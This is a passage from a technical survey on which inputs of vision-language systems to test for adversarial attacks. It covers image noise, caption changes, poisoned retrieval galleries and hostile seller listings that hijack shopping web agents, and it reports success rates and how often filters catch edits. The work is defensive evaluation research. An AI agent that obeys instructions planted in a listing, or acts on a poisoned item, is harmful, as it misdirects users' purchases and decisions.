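Zhou, Xu and Abad Rocamora and their colleagues don't test entailment, so any advice about it has to be inferred. Splitting a caption into claims and asking about each in several wordings should suit the task. In the earlier example, noise made the model misjudge each of four true claims with a probability of 0.2, and the caption lost its correct label 59% of the time. If the model took the majority answer across five wordings of each claim, the chance of misjudging a claim would fall to about 6%, and the caption would lose its label 21% of the time. This assumes that errors in different wordings are independent. They won't be when the noise has changed what the model detects in the image, so the real gain would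 be smaller. The method also offers no protection against a changed word in the caption.

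## Choosing which input to test in an application

Most defences reduce accuracy, add computing time or both, so a developer has to decide which input to test and protect first. The choice depends on whether an outsider (anyone other than the developer and the user) can change the input, how easily a small change makes the model fail, and how likely someone is to notice the change. Attack studies mostly measure how easily the model fails.

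A rough formula for the share of attempts on one input that do harm is

$$h = w \times s \times (1 - d)$$

Here *w* is 1 if an outsider can change the input and 0 if not, *s* is the attack success rate, and *d* is the share of changes that a person or a filter catches before the model acts on them. The formula assumes that successful changes are as easy to catch as unsuccessful ones.

An attacker may not be able to change the input to which a model is most sensitive. When Weissl and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on driving scenes, text-only changes made it fail on all ten photographs it had handled before any changes, while image-only changes made it fail on three, counting empty answers as failures. But if a car's developer writes the prompt once and stores it, no outsider can change the words. Then *w* is 0 for the text, and a test for attacks should concentrate on the image.

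The table applies the same reasoning to five kinds of application.

| Setting | Who supplies the image | Who writes the text | Which comparison applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-question assistant | The user, often from someone else's page or post | The user and the developer | Image-only, with questions the attacker hasn't seen |
| Product or image search | Sellers and website owners | Sellers write descriptions, users write queries | Stored image, stored description, then both, with the query unchanged |
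| Checking a caption on a news image | Whoever posts it | The same person | Image-only, text-only and joint, starting from false captions |
| Agent reading third-party pages or documents | Sellers, posters and document authors | The same people, plus the user's request | Image-only, text-only and joint, within one outsider's content |
| Driving system with a fixed prompt | The camera, which records whatever is in view | The developer | Image-only |

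### Questions about a photograph

A user who asks an assistant about a photograph normally has no reason to mislead it. But the photograph may come from someone else, such as the seller of a used car, who can alter the image but not the question. The relevant benchmark figure is therefore the image-only success rate on question answering. In all four models that Yin and colleagues tested on this task, image noise succeeded more often than one-word changes, so the input an outsider can alter is also the more sensitive one at those perturbation budgets.

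Their image-only rates may overstate how often an attacker who can't foresee the question would succeed, although QAVA's reported results suggest the difference can be small. A fair test would compute the noise with one set of questions and score the model on another.

Users phrase questions in many ways and make typing mistakes, but they don't search for the word most likely to mislead the model. Rewordings written by people, like those that exist for VQAv2, are therefore a better guide to how the model will handle users' questions than an adversarial word search.

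### Product and image search

In text-to-image search, users write the queries, while sellers and website owners supply the gallery. Joint success rates from retrieval studies combine a changed query with a changed photograph, but no single outsider normally controls both, so these rates rarely apply to search. A seller can change a photograph and its description together, which is the combination to test.

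Many newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a generative model writes an answer using the items the system finds. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a malicious seller who adds a doctored product image or caption so that a shopping assistant makes false recommendations. They added one false image-caption pair for each of 125 questions that the models couldn't answer without looking something up. The system used CLIP to find one stored item and LLaVA to answer. Without the false pairs, it answered 59.2% of the questions correctly.

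| Attacker's access | False pair retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Right answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
| Gradients of the retrieval model | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |

Ha and colleagues also found that adding false text alone does not compromise retrieval in this system, probably because it ranks stored items by comparing the query with their images. A false caption can influence the answer only if its image gets the pair retrieved. In a system that ranks written descriptions, the seller's text would affect both retrieval and the answer. Which stored input is worth attacking can therefore depend on how the system ranks items, even when the task and the generative model stay the same.

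An outsider with no control over the text can still make a system answer wrongly. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a single edited photograph to a gallery of 30,000 items without knowing which models the system used. The edit made the photograph support a wrong answer, for example by changing a colour or the number of objects. Depending on the gallery and models, the system both retrieved the photograph and gave the wrong answer in 40% to 65% of cases. The six answering models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when a model could answer correctly without any picture, the edited photograph led it to the wrong answer 62% of the time on average.

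Those rates are probably higher than they would be with a real gallery. The questions came from a dataset of facts found on the web, while the rest of the gallery was everyday photographs from MSCOCO or Flickr30K, so few pictures other than the edited one were relevant to the question. The rates also leave out the 27% of attempts in which editing failed to produce a picture that supported the wrong answer.

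The study also measured how often filters catch such changes. An image forgery detector flagged 3.9% of a sample of 180 edited photographs, and checks on automatically written descriptions of the same photographs blocked 22.8%. The description checks more often blocked earlier attacks that put the falsehood into text, and blocked one of those attacks every time. This suggests that *d* can be much lower for images than for text, at least with the filters tested.

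These edits are not small perturbations in the sense used for ALBEF or CLIP. A person who saw only the edited photograph would probably give the wrong answer too, so the model hasn't misread it. Training the image encoder to withstand noise would not help, and the developer would instead need to check where stored pictures come from or compare several independent sources.

Stored items can also affect a system if the company later trains its models on the gallery. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) studied tampered training data for image search and found that both the text and image encoders were vulnerable, but in different ways. Tests that change only the inputs to a finished model would miss this vulnerability.

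### Captions on news images

Someone who posts a news image with a caption controls both inputs, so they can perturb the image, the text or both. But the easiest way to mislead people is to leave the photograph unaltered and give it a false caption. Singh and Aneja (2024), in *NewsCaption*, call such posts cheapfakes. *NewsCLIPpings* (2021) showed that a computer can produce convincing examples, for instance by matching a caption with a real photograph of the person it names, taken in a different context.

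Detectors make many mistakes on such posts even when nobody has altered the pixels or searched for a misleading word. *COSMOS* (2021) reports up to 85% accuracy for a method that compares two captions for the same picture, and *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation* (2024) reports 68%. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (2025) notes that detectors tend to do poorly on kinds of news absent from their training data. Someone making such a post may therefore not need adversarial noise to evade detection.

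Visual entailment is the closest of the three main tasks, but its published attack rates are a poor guide here because a dishonest poster wants the checker to accept a false caption rather than reject a true one. A test for this setting should start with captions that the checker correctly rejects and count how many it accepts after each kind of change.

Some false captions would pass a checker even if its model read both inputs perfectly. The caption "Flooding in Hamburg this morning" may fit an old photograph of a flood in another city, because nothing in the picture shows the place or date. The checker needs outside information, such as earlier copies of the photograph, and making it less sensitive to noise won't provide that.

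### Agents that read other people's pages

A web agent is a program that uses a model to read pages and then clicks or types on the user's behalf. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 test tasks built on working copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change only their own listing or post. The attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as adding a particular product to the basket, which is a stricter standard than causing any wrong answer.

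Adding text to the listing succeeded 40% of the time against an agent based on GPT-4o. Image noise with a budget of 16/256 succeeded less often, and its success depended on how the agent processed pictures. The last column uses the formula for *h* to give the share of text changes a filter would have to catch before the image became an equally good target, assuming nobody notices the noise.

| How the agent processes pictures | Success of image noise | Text changes a filter must catch |
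|---|---|---|
| A public captioning model describes them | 31% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o describes them first | 19% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o sees only the page | 10% | 75% |

With the public captioning model, a defense that caught about a quarter of the text changes would make the image the better target. Wu and colleagues argue that image changes are harder to notice than added text and easier for an attacker to deny. They therefore recommend paying more attention to the image, even though changing the text worked better in their tests.

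Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, found the opposite ranking. They altered one picture, such as a product thumbnail, and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. Image noise of 16/255 succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across four agent set-ups and six older open models. Instructions added to the item's text succeeded 4.8% to 9.6% of the time. In tests that ran one of the agents to the end of the task, it completed the resulting purchase, booking or other selection in 86.9% of cases.

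In both studies, the input that looked weaker received the better-prepared attack. Han and colleagues computed the noise with full access to the model and the agent's code, but took their text from a template for a different attack, on form filling. Wu and colleagues chose their text for its effectiveness against GPT-4V, an earlier model from the same company, and had no access to GPT-4o's gradients. Neither result shows which input would be weaker if both attacks had the same access and effort.

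Testing both inputs together is also useful, because an image-only test with an honest description may understate the danger. In a simulated experiment by Wu and colleagues, attacks that added noise to a small picture succeeded 29% of the time when the picture stood alone, but 13% when the page also included text describing the original picture. Accurate text apparently helps the model resist the noise, but a seller who writes the description can omit or change that text.

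Documents blur the distinction between image and text inputs. If an agent receives a scanned contract as an image, the contract's words arrive as pixels, and whoever wrote it controls both the words and the appearance of the page. Testing only the text of the prompt would miss those words.

### Driving with a fixed prompt

If an application uses a fixed prompt, an attacker can't change the text but can still change the image. Yin and colleagues tested OFA on image captioning, where the prompt never changes, by altering only the image. The CIDEr score of its captions fell from 145.4 to 2.2. In one example, the model described a horse as a person.

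That attack adds digital noise, which someone at the roadside can't add to a car's camera images. But they can put an object or a sign in view, and some models follow misleading words in a picture, so an outsider can get words into the system even when the prompt is fixed. The most relevant test would place altered objects in real or simulated scenes and view them from several distances and angles.

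The driving tests by Weissl and colleagues instead cover ordinary damage. Under their most lenient rule, image-only changes made the four models fail on 30% to 100% of the usable photographs. But each model had only 6 to 20 usable photographs, because the models had already failed on 64% to 89% of the unaltered scenes. For these models, errors on unaltered scenes are a more urgent problem than perturbation.

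The prompt may also vary if passengers can give spoken instructions, because errors in speech recognition then enter the text. Weissl and colleagues list such errors among the reasons for testing prompts, and a developer should include them in tests even if no outsider can write to the prompt directly.

### An order for testing

An evaluator can turn these considerations into four steps:

1. List who can change each input, and how much of it. Leave inputs that no outsider can reach out of the attack tests, but still test them with ordinary errors.
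2. Test each remaining input alone, at several budgets. Give the attacks on both inputs the same access to the model and a similar amount of computing time.
3. If one outsider can change both inputs, test them together, with no more attempts in total than the single-input tests had.
4. Have people do the task with the altered inputs, and count a failure only if they still give the original answer.

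The single-input tests come before the joint test because they take fewer resources and because the joint result can't be interpreted without them. If changing the image alone already breaks nearly every example, a joint test can add little. The human check should cover a random sample of successful attacks from every test. Otherwise, changes that alter the right answer will inflate some tests' success rates more than others.

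In a shopping agent, for example, the user writes the request, the developer writes the instructions, and a seller controls one photograph and one description. The evaluator therefore leaves the request, the instructions and all other listings unchanged. Suppose the agent uses a public captioning model and the evaluator has 200 tasks that the agent completes correctly.

Anyone can download the captioning model, so the image attack may use its gradients. The text attack should have access to the same model, and both attacks should query the agent equally often. The evaluator tries several pixel budgets because the results can change quickly. In Han and colleagues' tests on shopping tasks, average success rose from 73.2% at 8/255 to 93.8% at 16/255. The text budget might start at one changed word and rise to a rewritten sentence. Added instructions should be tested separately because they are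 a different kind of change.

The results below are invented. They show how many of the 200 tasks fail before and after the human check.

| Input changed | Failures | Failures that pass the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Description | 72 (36%) | 32 (16%) |
| Both | 110 (55%) | 84 (42%) |

The photograph is the weaker input when only model errors are counted. The description looks weaker when all failures are counted, but in 40 of its 72 failures, people who read the new description also chose the seller's item. If the user wants a waterproof bag and the seller falsely adds "waterproof", the agent is right to choose that bag on the information it has. The remedy for those cases is to verify sellers' claims.

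The joint result adds little to this, because if the two changes worked independently, the expected rate after the check would be 1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.16) = 41%, almost the same as the 42% observed. The developer can therefore start with the photograph, for example by using a more robust captioning model, and then repeat the text test, because the description may then be the weaker input.

Small differences between rates shouldn't decide the order of testing. With 200 tasks, a rate near 30% or 40% has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. If each of Wu and colleagues' rates comes from all 200 of their tasks, the gap between 40% for text and 31% for the image could be due to chance, but the gap between 40% and 10% is too large for that.

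### How well benchmarks predict real risk

Sensitivity on a benchmark may be a poor guide to risk in use. Websites often compress pictures, which can remove some of the noise. In tests by Han and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced the success rate of image attacks from 91.9% to 75.2%. Attackers may also not know which model they face, and noise computed on one family of models produced the intended click on other families only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time. People who want to mislead a system often have simpler options, such as a false caption or an edited photograph.

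The tests also assume that the model encounters the altered content. Wu and colleagues start each task on the page that contains it, and Han and colleagues count only decisions for which the attacker's item is among the choices. An agent on a large shopping site might never open the altered listing, so a 90% success rate in these tests doesn't mean that 90% of purchases are at risk.

These conditions are good reasons not to treat published success rates as estimates of risk. They can even change which input is weaker, as transfer between models does in retrieval. But an evaluator can include most of them in the test by compressing the images as the website would and computing the noise on a model the attacker could plausibly obtain.

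An attacker does not always need to know exactly which model a system uses. Han and colleagues found that noise computed on one model succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on newer versions or close relatives of it, so a company that adapts a public model may be exposed even if it keeps its own version secret. Liang and colleagues' attack, which edits photographs, required no knowledge of the target's models. Compression is unlikely to undo edits such as changing a colour or removing an object.

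Resistance to adversarial noise matters least where simple misuse already works. A news checker that fails to catch real photographs with false captions gains little from an image encoder that can withstand noise of 2/255. Its developer should test false captions on unaltered photographs first, then altered pixels once the checker handles those well. Similarly, the developer of a shopping agent should test false descriptions and edited product photographs before computing any noise.
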